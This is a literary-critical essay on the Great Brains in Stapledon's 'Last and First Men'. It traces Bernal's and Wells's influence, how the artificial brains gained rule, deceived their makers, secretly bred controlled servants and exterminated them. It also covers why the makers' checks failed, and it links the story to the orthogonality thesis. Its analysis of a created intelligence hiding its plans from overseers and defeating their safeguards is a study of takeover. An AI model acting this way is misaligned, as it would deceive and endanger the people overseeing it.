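Bernal's book appeared the year before Stapledon's novel, so it could have influenced the novel. Boyarkina states that Bernal influenced Stapledon and says that some diary entries suggest this, but she does not quote or date them. Philmus reports that from about the start of the First World War the diaries seem to be little more than appointment books. They are therefore unlikely to show in any detail what Stapledon thought of a book in 1929, and the lack of any mention of Bernal's book would not prove that he hadn't read it.

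The SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* says that Stapledon acknowledged Bernal's influence in a preface, but the preface is to a later book, *Star Maker*. In it, Stapledon (1937) thanked Bernal for suggesting "certain ideas about artificial planets" and hoped he would not strongly disapprove of how the novel treated them. Bernal discusses artificial planets in his chapter "The World", which deals with space travel and permanent homes in space. The preface does not mention brains or *Last and First Men*.

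Crossley's evidence suggests a later date. He says that Stapledon received Bernal's book as a gift in February 1936, in time for it to affect *Star Maker*, which he was then writing. Crossley is a good source on this because Stapledon's widow had kept the study intact, with its library and manuscripts, and gave him unrestricted access.

The gift shows when Stapledon got that copy, and it makes an earlier reading somewhat less likely, since people do not usually give a friend a book they know he has read. He could still have borrowed the book in 1929 or read a review. He regularly read the journal *Nature* and kept cuttings from it with his drafts, and any of the Liverpool scientists he consulted might have described Bernal's ideas to him.

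Stapledon's failure to thank Bernal in 1930 is also weak evidence against Bernal's influence, because the 1930 preface did not acknowledge Wells either, and Stapledon had certainly read Wells. He did, however, readily acknowledge a smaller borrowing in 1937. On present evidence, Bernal's influence on the Great Brains is possible but unproved. The best argument for it is the distributed brain, and the best argument against it is the date of the gift. There is stronger evidence for the debts to *The War of the Worlds* and "The Last Judgment".

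### Progress or dead end

Even if Stapledon had read Bernal, he did not share Bernal's conclusion. Bernal admits that the new man will look "strange, monstrous and inhuman" to anyone new to the idea, but regards him as the logical outcome of humanity as it now exists. Once brains can connect directly, Bernal expects people to share memories and feelings and to lose much of their fear of death, because the compound mind will survive its members. He calls this a state of ecstasy. Stapledon's Great Brains have the wireless equipment for such a union, but they use it to exchange results.

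Bernal recognised the risks. He called his description a fable and devoted a separate chapter, "The Devil", to the desires and fears that might stop people from getting so far. In a 1968 foreword he still considered that chapter the most important, though too Freudian in its language. He also expected transformed people to take control of the medical profession that transforms others, which is roughly how the first Great Brain comes to direct the making of the rest. But the Great Brains keep a few of their makers in cages, while Bernal, according to the SF Encyclopedia, foresaw the adventurous leaving for space and the people who prefer home living on Earth in a kind of reservation, under benevolent supervision.

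Bernal writes that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end" and that mechanised man continues the true line of evolution. Stapledon reverses this by making his Great Brains the dead end, as Boyarkina also describes them. The species they design to replace themselves has a complete human body.

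## How the Great Brains came to rule and destroyed their makers

The first Great Brain gradually comes to govern because he enjoys solving problems and people like his solutions. He does not seize power, and nobody appoints him. The party that proposed him meant to put him in charge of all human affairs, but its members have been dead for thousands of years by the time he is fit for the job, and the narrator mentions no law or ceremony that carries out their plan.

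### From ward of the state to autocrat

The Third Men had kept a sacred person in official custody once before. During their musical age, described in chapter X of the Standard Ebooks text, an emperor locked the prophet of the new religion in a temple and treated him as an oracle. Able rulers interpreted his sayings and built a sensible legal system on them. The official music drove the prophet mad within a few years, which made him more useful to the authorities. The officials who looked after the helpless infant brain might have hoped to control the interpretation of its sayings in the same way. But the brain outgrew its keepers, and by the age of about sixty it had turned its tutors into clerks.

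The hundreds of servants who collect information and specimens for the Great Brain often no longer understand what their errands are for. They carefully hide this from the public, who respect them all the more because the errands are so mysterious (chapter XI of the Standard Ebooks text). Nothing suggests that the Great Brain tells them to hide it. They are protecting their own standing, but they also protect his, because they see more of his work than anyone else and the public has to rely on what they say.

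His discoveries soon go beyond what any of the people he rules could check. He reconstructs the history of life and of the earlier human species, works out relativity and quantum theory, and counts the planetary systems in much of the remote universe. He creates new departments of state to record all this in an artificial language of his own. Each department has many colleges of specialists, bred and educated for the work, who understand their own field "to some extent". Only the Great Brain understands how the fields fit together, so none of the Third Men can judge his knowledge as a whole.

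At first the Great Brain takes no interest in the society that feeds and adores him. In time he begins to enjoy suggesting brilliant solutions to its problems. People ask for his advice more and more often, and follow it, until he is autocrat of the state. The narrator says that he is far more secure than an ordinary tyrant because of his intelligence, his complete detachment and the people's superstitious reverence. His detachment probably helps because people have less reason to resent a ruler who has no relatives to promote, no enemies to punish and no use for luxury.

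He cares nothing for his subjects' "petty troubles", but he is determined that a harmonious, healthy and potent race shall serve him. Since sick or quarrelsome people make poor servants, he does much of what a kind ruler would do. His subjects could discover what he cared about only if their welfare conflicted with his research, and for thousands of years there is no serious conflict.

The narrator admits that a creature without sympathy may seem a strange ruler for a species as emotional as the Third Men, but explains that the Great Brain has built up "a very accurate behaviouristic psychology". Behaviourism, which the American psychologist John B. Watson launched in 1913, tries to predict and control what people do without relying on what they report about their feelings. The Great Brain takes up this kind of psychology as a rest from physics and astronomy. The narrator compares him to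 a skilful master of animals, who knows exactly how much he can expect of them. The Third Men are also skilled with animals, but they rely on an intuitive sympathy that he lacks.

His handling of their religion shows his method. He despises their worship of life and their admiration for animals and plants, but he learns not to seem hostile to either, and uses both for his own ends. When he needs animals for experiments, he assures people that he is working towards "the further improvement of all types", which sounds like orthodox vital art, though animals interest him only as experimental material. He ignores the usual methods of preventing pain, and his people also help him because the animals' suffering fascinates them and reawakens a love of cruelty they had long suppressed.

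### How the Third Men became servants

At first, the Great Brain rules only the nation that built him. The communicants' nation collapses, and his nation gradually comes to dominate the planet, though the narrator does not say when. Three thousand years after his own beginning, he has made ten thousand other Great Brains, and the Third Men have to work for all of them.

The narrator says that the whole race sank slowly and imperceptibly into a menial position, which the Third Men nevertheless found irksome. They may not have noticed the change because their lives were so short. The second generation of Great Brains carries on its research for about another three thousand years before the crisis, so the whole process takes some six thousand years. Few Third Men live to fifty, so more than a hundred lifetimes separate the scholars who taught the infant brain from the labourers who finally rebel.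 The first Great Brain, whose makers expected him to be immortal, could have watched the whole change.

The Third Men still have the vital art, but it has become an increasingly stereotyped ritual. The Great Brains use prestige and persuasion to quell occasional stirrings of rebellion. The narrator mentions no army or police in this period, and as far as he tells us, the Third Men could stop working for the Great Brains at any time until the crisis.

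Boyarkina (2024), in *Utopias and Dystopias in Last and First Men (1930)*, observes that Stapledon describes successful partnerships between different species elsewhere, such as in *Star Maker*, but only where both partners are highly developed spiritually. She thinks neither the Third Men nor the Fourth Men are developed enough. She also sees the influence of Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), in which humanity has split into the idle Eloi and the Morlocks, who work underground. In both books one species depends on another's labour and the two end up as enemies. But the Morlocks, who still tend the machinery, come to prey on the Eloi, whereas in Stapledon the idle species destroys the species that works for it.

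### The orders that caused the revolt

When the Great Brains run short of new lines of research, their frustration makes them worse rulers. They develop foolish whims and cravings, which they hide from themselves "under a cloak of excuses". All day they watch their servants move about freely, live in groups and make love, and they feel a cold jealousy that they consider beneath their notice. They start to treat the Third Men less justly, and serious grievances arise.

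This complicates the lesson Boyarkina (2025) draws from the episode, that a lack of feelings does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Her conclusion holds for the story as a whole, but the Great Brains govern competently as long as they are dispassionate. Their decisions deteriorate when they begin to have feelings that they cannot satisfy, will not admit to, and have never learned to deal with.

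The Great Brains then begin a major revival of research. They plan to increase their number from about ten thousand to about ten million and to devote the planet's resources to research far more strictly than before. The Third Men would have to accept more work and less pleasure. Stapledon does not explain how they could have supported so many rulers. The first Great Brain had hundreds of servants. If each of the ten million had needed only a hundred workers, the total would have been a billion, but the narrator calls the world population "rather scanty" when the Third Men first debated the super-brain.

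According to the narrator, the Third Men would once have accepted the extra work willingly, for the glory of serving superhuman brains, but by now they have lost their blind devotion. They still judge living things as breeders do, and they murmur that their forefathers' great experiment has been a great disaster and that the Great Brains, for all their "devilish cunning", are "mere abortions". The narrator used the same word for the builders' first failed embryos.

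Two further orders bring on the crisis. The Great Brains announce that all useless animals must be slaughtered, because their upkeep is too great an economic burden on the world community. They also announce that in future only they will practise the vital art.

The two orders are very likely to cause a rebellion. The vital art had kept people content to leave government to the old priesthood, and it was also a religious duty. The Third Men believed that mankind as a whole was the ultimate artist under God, so a ban on the art would take away their place in the universe along with their favourite occupation. The first Great Brain had understood his people well enough to make use of their religion, but he and his colleagues now attack it directly.

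The Great Brains may no longer be thinking clearly. Rulers who want ten million brains have a real reason not to feed useless animals, but this could also be one of the excuses that hide their jealousy. The narrator does not say which. Banning the art would free people's time for other work, but it would also deprive the servants of something they enjoy and their masters do not. The timing is poor in any case, because the Great Brains provoke a rebellion before they have finished the weapon that will defeat it.

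### The revolt

The announcement divides the Third Men. Many of those who serve the Great Brains directly are in favour of complete obedience, although the orders distress them deeply. The majority refuse to allow the slaughter or to give up the art. They argue that killing the animals would blot out many of the most beautiful features of the universe, and that the Life God would surely avenge the outrage. They call on "all true human beings" to depose the tyrants, and they point out that this would be easy:

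- If someone cuts the cables from the underground generating stations, the pumps will stop sending blood to most of the brain turrets.
- A few Great Brains control their own wind or water power. They still need food, so it is enough to stop delivering it to their digestion plants.

Cutting the cables would have killed the Brains much faster, since a human brain without a blood supply loses consciousness within seconds and begins to suffer lasting damage within minutes. But the personal attendants shrink from this because they have devoted their lives to the Brains, "proudly and even in a manner lovingly". The farmers decide to withhold supplies instead. Stapledon does not say why the farmers leave the cables alone. Perhaps the attendants control access to the generating stations, or the farmers expect hunger to be enough.

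Hunger nearly defeats the Great Brains. They arm their attendants with ingenious weapons, and the attendants kill so many rebels that too few people are left to work the fields, which makes the food shortage worse. Some of the Great Brains starve to death, along with many of their servants, and the surviving servants begin to go over to the rebels. The Third Men are now certain that the Great Brains will soon be powerless and that natural beings will control the planet again.

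For some centuries, however, the Great Brains have been secretly looking for a way to dominate the Third Men more thoroughly. For this they use the communicants' descendants, mediums who survived the collapse of the nation that bred them. People treat these mediums with what the narrator calls "half-contemptuous reverence". They still believe that the mediums have a special share of the divine spirit, but think them too holy for their sayings to bear on practical affairs.

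The Great Brains need servants who can fight, farm and solve problems on the spot. The mediums suit this purpose because they carry out suggestions intelligently but cannot criticise them. The Great Brains build Martian units into the mediums' nervous systems, which puts the new variety in "telepathic" contact with its masters and lets them control its will absolutely, even at a great distance. The narrator calls the result "a race of living and even intelligent machines".

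The first Great Brain had to work out how much his people would put up with and keep his demands within that limit. His successors do not need this psychology because their servants are controlled.

It also joins the two projects that had first divided the Third Men. The breeding of communicants, which the world state approved, now supplies soldiers for the super-brains that most people had rejected.

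At the last moment the Great Brains send out an army of controlled servants with their most efficient lethal weapons. The remaining attendants discover too late that they have been helping to produce their own replacements. They had apparently worked on the new variety without knowing its purpose, as earlier servants had run errands they did not understand. The attendants join the rebels and die with them. Within a few months the Great Brains have destroyed all the Third Men except the docile variety and a few specimens caged for experiments.

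Within a few years they also exterminate every type of animal they do not know to be directly or indirectly necessary to human life. They keep no specimens, because they have already studied these animals "through and through".

### Why the makers' checks failed

The Third Men seemed to have several means of controlling what they had made. None was imaginary, and together they almost worked.

The Great Brains depended completely on others for their physical needs. They could not move, feed themselves or repair a cable, and some of them starved. More died of starvation in the later war with the Fifth Men, though explosives killed others. The Third Men could not use this weakness to win their revolt, because the attendants, who were probably in the best position to stop the pumps, would not do it. The farmers were willing to act, but their method was so slow that the Great Brains had time to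 finish their new servants.

The makers also had the advantage of numbers, since there were only about ten thousand Great Brains. The rebels had counted on a struggle between their species and its rulers, but the Great Brains always had Third Men to fight for them. They used one part of the species against another, and when that part began to desert, they used a third group, which could not desert.

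The attendants looked after the machinery, read the gauges and could walk about inside the brain, so they should have been the first to notice any danger to the public. They failed as a safeguard because they were loyal to the Great Brains, having spent their lives caring for them and gained their prestige from that work. Hunger finally made them change sides, but by then they had helped to kill a large part of the rebel workforce, and their help was worth much less.

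The Third Men could also refuse to work, though the narrator never mentions a legal right to do so. The Great Brains needed food every day, so the possibility of a strike may have restrained them while they had no other source of labour. Once the controlled servants could replace the Third Men, withholding work no longer gave the Third Men any bargaining power, and the Great Brains lost their main practical reason for keeping the Third Men alive.

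All these checks depended on the Third Men seeing the danger in time to act, but they knew very little about what their rulers were doing. They could not follow the research, and the attendants had hidden their own ignorance since the early days. The Great Brains kept their work on the controlled servants secret for centuries. The builders had set an example by starting the super-brain project in secret.

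### Disobedience or a badly chosen goal

In 2001 a contributor to an internet mailing list speculated that if great brains arrived before people had access to super-intelligent AI, some of them would want to take over the world. In *Re*, Fehlinger (2001) replied that this is "exactly what they do" in Stapledon's novel, and quoted the passage about the army of slaves. They do take over, but it is less clear that they ever wanted to rule. The first Great Brain ignores politics until he finds it entertaining, and when he and his colleagues finally claim the whole planet, they want its resources for research.

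Their makers had intended to give them the planet anyway, and a universal ruler without tenderness or group feeling is close to what the founding party asked for. But the party had not asked for its own descendants to be exterminated, so whether the Great Brains escaped their makers' purposes depends on how one accounts for the extermination.

This can reasonably be called disobedience. The party said that people could hand over control "safely", which in any ordinary sense means that the ruler will not kill everyone who handed it over. The Great Brains also act as though they know their subjects have not agreed to what they are doing. The first one pretends to respect a religion he despises. He claims to be improving all types of animal, but he and his descendants eventually wipe most of them out. They prepare the controlled servants in secret, for centuries, while the Third Men are still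 feeding them. They would have had less to hide if they had believed they were carrying out their makers' wishes. The jealousy that sours their government was not part of the design, so at least some of the injustice comes from a fault in the creatures.

It is difficult to find an instruction that the Great Brains disobeyed. The founders never said what the ruler should do if his work conflicted with his subjects' welfare. The later Third Men do object to the slaughter, but as subjects of an autocrat whose rule their ancestors have accepted for thousands of years. According to the founders' own theory, these Third Men are the "bundle of relics" and the Great Brain is the true man, so it is hard to see why his judgement should give way to theirs.

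Their vital art also leaves the matter unsettled. Its orthodox rules forbade anyone to make a type that thrived by destroying a higher one, while the makers of monsters found an exquisite tragic beauty in a lowly creature exterminating a higher one. Whether these standards apply to the massacre depends on whether a Great Brain ranks above or below a Third Man. The founders thought he would rank above, but their opponents thought he would be a badly made animal.

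Boyarkina argues that the goal was at fault, because the Third Men wanted to improve the human species without clearly understanding what in human nature needed improving, and so they produced a dystopia. Her 2025 article adds that even very good intentions do not guarantee a successful successor species. This explains most of the story without any treachery. The builders wanted intellect and removed nearly everything else, including whatever would have made the Great Brains care about the Third Men whose deaths they ordered. The Great Brains then treated people like everything else, as either useful research material or obstacles.

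But her explanation is incomplete, because the builders did not get quite the mind they had described. The proposal asked for "intelligent coordination of behaviour", which is a practical skill and a fair description of good government. The Great Brain has that skill but uses it as a hobby. He is driven by curiosity, which the proposal never mentioned. If he had cared most about coordinating human behaviour well, he would still have been a cold ruler, but he would have had a reason to keep some humans. The narrator also doesn't record him answering the one question the founders thought of putting to him, which was about immortality. He does solve the problems of good and evil, mind and its object, the one and the many, and truth and error, at least to his own satisfaction.

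So the makers made two mistakes. They didn't ask for a super-brain that cared about the people who would live under him, and that omission was enough to make him dangerous. They also gave him a curiosity they had not requested, which determined what he would sacrifice those people for. The lies and the secret breeding programme are the best evidence of disobedience, but they fit this explanation too. A ruler who cares only about his research, and who depends on people with other priorities, has good reason to deceive them and to look for servants who have no priorities of their own.

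## Why intellect alone failed the Great Brains

The Great Brains sacrificed their makers for research that had begun to stall before the revolt. By then they had mastered physics, biology and the history of the earlier human species, and the first of them had "casually solved" several ancient philosophical problems.

According to chapter XI of the Standard Ebooks text, the Great Brains find it harder and harder to think of new lines of research. They still have many details to learn about their own planet, and far more about the stars, but they see no prospect of a new field that might throw light on "the essential nature of things". Their knowledge seems to them "perfectly systematic, yet wholly enigmatic". They increasingly feel that, although they know almost everything in a sense, they really know nothing.

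The narrator never gives an example of a question the Great Brains can't answer. They seem to want to know what the universe amounts to, but their formulae describe only how it behaves. Perhaps no intellect could find this out. Stapledon (1929) says in *A Modern Theory of Ethics* that people can deduce a few laws of nature and discover others, but that the existence of any activity at all is "entirely beyond the reach of reason".

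When the Great Brains get stuck, they cannot turn for a while to company, exercise or art, as a normal mind can. Over several thousand years, they arrive at three successive explanations of their failure.

### More brains, then better brains

The Great Brains first blame their failure on there being too few of them, so they plan the thousandfold increase that provokes the revolt. The narrator does not say whether they carry out this plan after they win. The war had given them an aim, and when it ends they become obsessed with their failure again. They realise that they are practically no nearer the ultimate truth than the Third Men were, and that both are "infinitely far from it". They decide that the deeper problems require more than "mere bulk of brain".

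The Great Brains have some evidence that adding more brains would not help. They had already gone from one brain to ten thousand, and learned a great deal without getting closer to what they most wanted to know. If the distance is infinite, no finite number of brains will cover it. But the ten thousand all came from the cells of one individual. Despite their different posts and specialities, they shared his ruling curiosity and his indifference to everything else, so the increase was a poor test of what a more varied group could do. Stapledon makes a related point about human society, which he says is no richer when two people make an identical discovery than when one person makes it. He wants each person to contribute something original.

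The Great Brains' second explanation is that their brains are of the wrong kind. They think they need a "new brain-quality", capable of a form of insight that is impossible for them, and they hope to get it by remaking their own tissue. Since they have no model for such tissue, they look for hints in the brains of the captive Third Men. The narrator says they are also motivated, without knowing it, by jealousy of the natural and better balanced species that made them.

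The experiments take several forms:

- They keep some captives alive with their brains spread out permanently on a laboratory table, and watch the tissue under a microscope as the captives react.
- They drive others into extreme states of mental abnormality.
- They keep others in perfect health of body and mind, and then destroy them with a carefully contrived tragic experience.
- They produce new types of Third Men in the hope of a higher kind of mind, but get only every variety of insanity.

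The Great Brains continue this work for some thousands of years, so they must have bred many generations of captives. The work fails completely as a search for better brain tissue, and it gradually slackens.

The experiments are hard to justify by the standards of Stapledon's *A Modern Theory of Ethics*, even if a Great Brain is a higher being than a Third Man. Stapledon accepts that the needs of a higher being can sometimes outweigh those of lower ones. He imagines a shipwreck in which it would be best to save one exceptional person rather than many others. But he doubts that anyone may act on his own estimate of his importance, because people judge themselves less reliably than they judge anything else. The Great Brains consult no one else, and they later decide that they had misjudged the captives.

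### What the captives taught them

The Great Brains had always known that the Third Men valued many things they did not, and had put this down to the Third Men's low mental development. As the Great Brains watch the captives, they learn to separate fundamental desires from accidental cravings that clear thinking would have dismissed. Several of the values they had despised turn out to be fundamental. The captives value one another, and some will sacrifice themselves for others. They also value love itself, take their art very seriously, and find excellence in the activity of human and animal bodies. They appreciate these things with "the same clear-sighted conviction" that the Great Brains bring to knowledge.

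The narrator does not say which experiments taught the Great Brains this. The contrived tragedies seem the most likely, because to break a healthy mind with a loss, an experimenter has to find out what that mind cannot bear to lose.

The method also has a parallel in the ethics book, where Stapledon argues that an observer can infer an organism's needs by carefully studying its behaviour. He distinguishes fundamental, lasting needs from superficial, fleeting ones, which are easy to notice and often express the fundamental needs in a distorted form. The difficulty of discovering fundamental needs may partly explain why the Great Brains misread their subjects for so long.

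The Great Brains' third explanation for their failure is that their intellectual limits matter, but "the limitation of their insight into values" is a far more serious weakness. They trace this to a "paucity of body and lower brain tissues", which they cannot remedy because they would have to rebuild themselves too radically.

This conclusion is close to the view of the governors who had opposed the super-brain as an inharmonious being, but the Great Brains care about the defect because it limits what they can know.

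### Feelings they had and a recognition they lacked

The narrator gives the Great Brains several strong feelings, so a lack of emotion does not explain their failure. The first Great Brain enjoys handiwork, finds physics and astronomy exciting, and writes a history of life for his own pleasure. His successors feel jealousy and frustration, and some go insane from an obsession with thinking.

The Great Brains also knew about other people's feelings. The first Great Brain could predict the Third Men's emotions well enough to govern them for thousands of years.

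The Great Brains lacked the idea that the Third Men might be right about anything. Suppose a Great Brain considers killing the useless animals. He can predict that the Third Men will be distressed, and he treats their distress as a fact about them, much as a keeper would treat a bear's. It does not occur to him that they may have noticed something about the animals that he has missed. After the experiments he can take that possibility seriously, although he still feels nothing for animals.

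This casts doubt on the first Great Brain's early solution to the problem of good and evil. He reached it while he regarded nearly everything other people valued as a mistake, and the narrator says only that it satisfied him.

The Great Brains also take a narrow interest in the objective world, which matters to them "solely as a vast stimulus to intellection". Stapledon argues that a mathematician has two pleasures that are easy to confuse, delight in his own agility and delight in the beauty of what he is studying. The Great Brains have plenty of the first, but they feel the second only for formulae and principles, not for the stars and animals that the formulae describe.

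### The argument in full

The Great Brains state their reasoning in one short speech, which leaves out several steps. With those steps restored, it runs roughly as follows:

1. We care most for knowing.
2. We have far more brain than any earlier species, but we have stopped making progress towards full knowledge.
3. The Third Men value love, one another, art and bodily activity as clear-sightedly as we value knowledge.
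4. When a being values something clear-sightedly, it has noticed a real worth in that thing. We have therefore missed some real values.
5. Nobody can attain full knowledge without insight into values.
6. We lack this insight because we have too little body and lower brain, and we cannot change that.
7. Only a mind "more penetrating and more broadly based" than ours can therefore attain full knowledge.
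8. We can make such a mind, attain our goal through it at second hand, and use all our powers in the process.
9. It would be irrational not to make it.

The fourth and fifth steps are not in the speech, and the Great Brains do not defend them. Most of the arguments for them come from the theory of value that Stapledon had published the year before.

Stapledon developed that theory by drawing on two other philosophers, G. E. Moore and G. C. Field. Moore held that goodness is a simple, indefinable quality that things have whether or not anyone wants them. Field replied that merely knowing about a quality cannot move anyone to act, so goodness must depend on desire. Stapledon agreed with Moore that goodness is objective and with Field that it depends on something unfulfilled, but he replaced desire with need. A plant, for example, needs light whether or not it is conscious. By "good" he meant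 the fulfilment of any such tendency or capacity, and by "better" a fuller fulfilment.

On this theory, a being first becomes aware of a need, its own or someone else's, and only then desires to meet it. The need exists before the being recognises it, so a mind that cannot recognise it misses part of the world.

For Stapledon, the best state of affairs is the greatest possible fulfilment of all the universe's capacities. Among human beings, this means a community of highly developed people, each of whom takes up other people's needs as directly as his own. He tentatively calls the political aim "personalistic socialism" and says that it should raise people's capacities rather than establish a particular form of organisation. Twenty years later, in *Personality and Liberty*, Stapledon (1949) still links personality and community, saying that nobody can strike the right balance between liberty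 and discipline without a clear view of both. He defines a personality as the product of the objective universe's impact on a particular experiencing subject.

The Great Brains take in more of the universe than anyone before them, but they have almost no community. They exchange results by radio and care no more for one another than for "mechanical calculators". The Second Men had a much better basis for community, with an innate interest in personality and a gift for seeing one another as unique persons with special needs.

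### Why love should help anyone understand the cosmos

The claim that full knowledge requires insight into values needs a good deal of support. An astronomer who loves nobody can measure a star as accurately as one with a happy family. The worth of love does not seem to bear on the structure of the atom, which the Great Brains worked out without such insight.

One reply is that love is part of the cosmos. Stapledon believed in emergence, the view that organised wholes behave in new ways that nobody could predict from the parts taken separately. Living things emerge from matter, minds from living things, and companionship, loyalty and love from groups of minds. He calls human society the highest system of emergent tendencies known to us, and says it is both a means to fuller knowledge and a richer form of reality. If so, when the Great Brains treated people like the contents of a test-tube,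 they neglected some of their best evidence about what matter can do.

This shows that their survey of the universe was incomplete, but they may not have needed to appreciate love to complete it, since they could have studied affection as they studied everything else.

A better reply comes from the last chapters of the ethics book, where Stapledon describes a state he calls ecstasy. A person in this state discovers an unsuspected excellence in the whole of the familiar world and finds it worthy of worship, without learning any hidden facts. This would answer the Great Brains' complaint well, because they have every fact in its place and still find the whole enigmatic. If they are failing to see an excellence in the whole, another formula will not reveal it to them.

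For Stapledon, ecstasy consists in admiring the world for itself. He thinks people can recognise it most clearly when they care intensely about something and face its defeat. The Great Brains have failed to get the knowledge they care intensely about, but they are poor candidates for ecstasy because they have only ever used the world to stimulate their thinking.

Stapledon called ecstasy the supremely satisfying experience of life, but recommended "a strict agnosticism" about whether it reveals anything true. It might be only a trick of the human constitution, so a premise that depends on it is no more than a possibility.

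The Great Brains could have relied on a weaker premise. Elsewhere in the book, Stapledon says that developing all the mind's capacities is necessary for discovering anything better that is now inconceivable. Investigators who have tried every approach they can think of, and then learn that other minds have capacities they lack, have good reason to experiment with a mind that has those capacities, even if they are not certain that love will help. The Great Brains, however, speak as if they already knew it would.

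### Whether values have to be facts

If values are only tastes, the Great Brains have learned about the psychology of the Third Men but nothing about love or art. Someone who does not enjoy music misses a pleasure but is not necessarily ignorant of anything. The Great Brains say that they lack insight, so their argument works only if a mind can be right or wrong about values.

The Third Men's conviction cannot settle this, because people can be firmly convinced and still be wrong. The Third Men used their theory that pain is a kind of excellence to justify hurting animals. The Great Brains apply the test of clear thinking, but the narrator does not explain how the test works or what it implies about cruelty.

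Stapledon has a fairly good answer to the problem of cruelty. Someone who loves another person takes up that person's needs, while someone who tortures an animal thwarts the animal's, however strongly either of them feels. He also explains how people come to admire bad things. Every mistaken judgement of value, he argues, begins with something that really is good. The Third Men might be right that intense experience has some value but wrong about what follows from it.

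Stapledon is less sure how to answer someone who regards the whole matter as a question of taste. He imagines absurd worlds in which everyone is devoted to drink or sport and perfectly satisfied. He feels that these people are still making a mistake, because their lives involve only "a mere fringe of the real", but he admits that a logical ground for this conviction is very hard to find. The Great Brains pass much the same judgement on their own way of life, so their judgement needs that ground too.

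### Whether study alone could be enough

If values are facts about needs, and an observer can infer needs from behaviour, it is not obvious why anyone should need a body to learn about values. Strengthening Stapledon's case that values are objective therefore appears to weaken the Great Brains' case for a body.

The Great Brains learn enough about values by study to design a species capable of love, though they will never experience love themselves. The narrator calls this "a miracle of pure intellectual skill" and compares them to a blind race that studies physics and then invents organs of sight.

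Moore had similarly compared defining "good" for someone who has never met it to describing yellow to a colour-blind man, in an argument that Stapledon discusses in his work on ethics. Stapledon thought that a person who had met the same quality in another setting might come to recognise it. He identified that quality as fulfilment, and his most ordinary example was a successful sneeze. A Great Brain has never loved anyone, but he knows what it is to want an answer and get one. He recognises the Third Men's love as a genuine kind of valuing by comparing it with his own regard for knowledge.

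A body might still matter because it directs attention. Stapledon thinks instinct often comes before love, though he denies that love is merely instinct. Parental instinct makes a parent attend to a child, and the parent can then discover that the child has needs of its own. The Great Brains had no such instinct to make them attend to people. Attendants walked about inside them for thousands of years, but the Brains learned what those people valued only as a by-product of research on brain tissue.

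A body might also affect what a mind does with its knowledge. Stapledon holds that anyone who notices a thing striving is at least inclined to wish it success, as people do when they watch a salmon trying to jump a waterfall. The Great Brains watched their captives struggle and went on with the experiments. Stapledon explains such failures in human beings by saying that an organism's established tendencies can resist what it has come to know. Curiosity would be a strong tendency of this kind in a creature built around it.

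He adds that people can keep up their higher and more impersonal aims only if their primitive needs get "a moderate fulfilment". That would explain why the Great Brains were dispassionate while research went well and suffered from cravings when it did not. The explanation fits them imperfectly, because their builders had tried to leave out most of the primitive needs, though the Brains' jealousy of people who move about and make love suggests that some traces remained.

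These replies support a weaker claim than the Great Brains make. A mind without much of a body could learn a lot about values, but would have little reason to look for them and might not care about what it found.

### The aim that never changes

The discovery changes what the Great Brains believe about values, but their speech still begins with "It is our nature to care most for knowing". They want love, art and bodily life in their successor because they expect these things to make it better at knowing. They do not mention the harm they have done to the Third Men. The narrator says they begin to work on the surviving captives "in a new spirit", but reports no remorse. They later fail to sympathise with the new species and try to tyrannise it.

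Stapledon discusses people who know what would be best and choose something else. One of his examples is a man with a chronic disease who relieves his own suffering instead of doing something he believes would greatly benefit society. The man feels a conflict between what he wants and what he thinks he ought to do, but the Great Brains feel no such conflict. They have just found that other beings value love as clear-sightedly as they value knowledge. This might have led them to ask whether knowledge deserves to come first, but they treat their preference as a fixed fact about themselves and reason from it.

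This is consistent with what later writers on AI call the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It is harder to reconcile with Stapledon's view that a being's aims tend to widen as its knowledge grows, unless something in the being resists.

The Great Brains nevertheless choose to make the kind of mind that Stapledon recommends. His practical ideal includes finding ways to produce people with a "wider span and deeper penetration" of knowledge and a more generous will. The Great Brains want the knowledge, and they argue for the generosity only because they have come to believe that the knowledge depends on it.

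## The Fifth Men, the successors the Great Brains designed

The Great Brains spend many centuries planning the new species before trying to create it. EBSCO's summary of the novel says they create it to escape despair, but the narrator gives a less emotional motive. The Brains have concluded that only a broader mind than theirs could reach full knowledge.

### The specification

The Great Brains planned an essentially normal human being, improved in every part, and chapter XI of the Standard Ebooks text describes the plan at length. Most of the planned features correct a flaw in the Great Brains themselves.

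| Feature | Great Brain | Fifth Man, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Hands and a shrivelled remnant, fixed in a building | A complete human body of giant size |
| Brain | Spread through a turret forty feet across | As large as the body can carry and feed, and no larger |
| Instincts | Curiosity and the impulse to make things | Anger, fear, curiosity, humour, tenderness, egoism, sexual passion and sociality, none of them uncontrollable |
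| Attitude to himself | An instrument of knowing | Chiefly a social and intellectual being |
| Attitude to others | Useful or in the way | Loyal first to the organised community of all minds, and able to love individuals of every kind |
| Reproduction | Servants grow a copy from one of his cells | Sex and parenthood |
| Lifespan | No natural limit | Maturity at two hundred, and full vigour for at least three thousand years |

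The Great Brains find the limit on brain size the hardest to work within. The creature has to carry his brain and supply it from his own blood, so a larger brain needs a sturdier body. A body twice as tall, in the same proportions, weighs eight times as much, but its bones have only four times the cross-sectional area. The narrator does not give this arithmetic, but it explains why the Great Brains spend centuries inventing stronger bone and muscle, and why the finished Fifth Men, who are more than twice as tall as present-day people, have extremely massive legs. The designers save energy with new gut microbes that make digestion easier, and they make up for the brain's small size by organising its cells more efficiently. The brain still has twice the capacity of the Second Men's.

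The Great Brains revise the instincts one by one, changing both the behaviour each one produces and what triggers it. Present-day people achieve unselfish love, art and religion only through laborious discipline, whereas the Fifth Men are to be born inclined towards them. The Great Brains also keep the primitive forms of the instincts, because they have concluded that a mind of either sex cannot develop fully without sexual intercourse and parenthood. Births must be rare in a species that lives for thousands of years, so they plan a very long childhood to give each adult more years as a parent.

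Telepathy is the main feature of the Fifth Men that corrects another species' mistake. The Martians' group mind had been inferior to its members because it left out whatever was distinctive in each. The Great Brains plan for the Fifth Men to carry Martian units in their brain cells, but they want the telepathic faculty to stay subordinate so that nobody becomes "a mere resonator of the herd". In the finished species, each person can shut out the others at will, and contact enriches individuals without blending them.

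### Why the Fifth Men must die

Some of the Great Brains want to make the new species immortal, like themselves. The others win the argument, saying that the Fifth Men are only a transitional type, so it would be "safer" to give them a long but finite life and remove any temptation to think of themselves as life's final expression. A Fifth Man's heart will stop at the first serious symptom of decay.

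The party that first proposed a super-brain had also promised safety, without saying what the danger was or what would prevent it. The Great Brains at least name a risk, complacency, and build in a restriction. But they take no recorded precaution against a quarrel with their creatures. Their reasoning is also doubtful, because they were immortal themselves and still concluded that something better should follow them.

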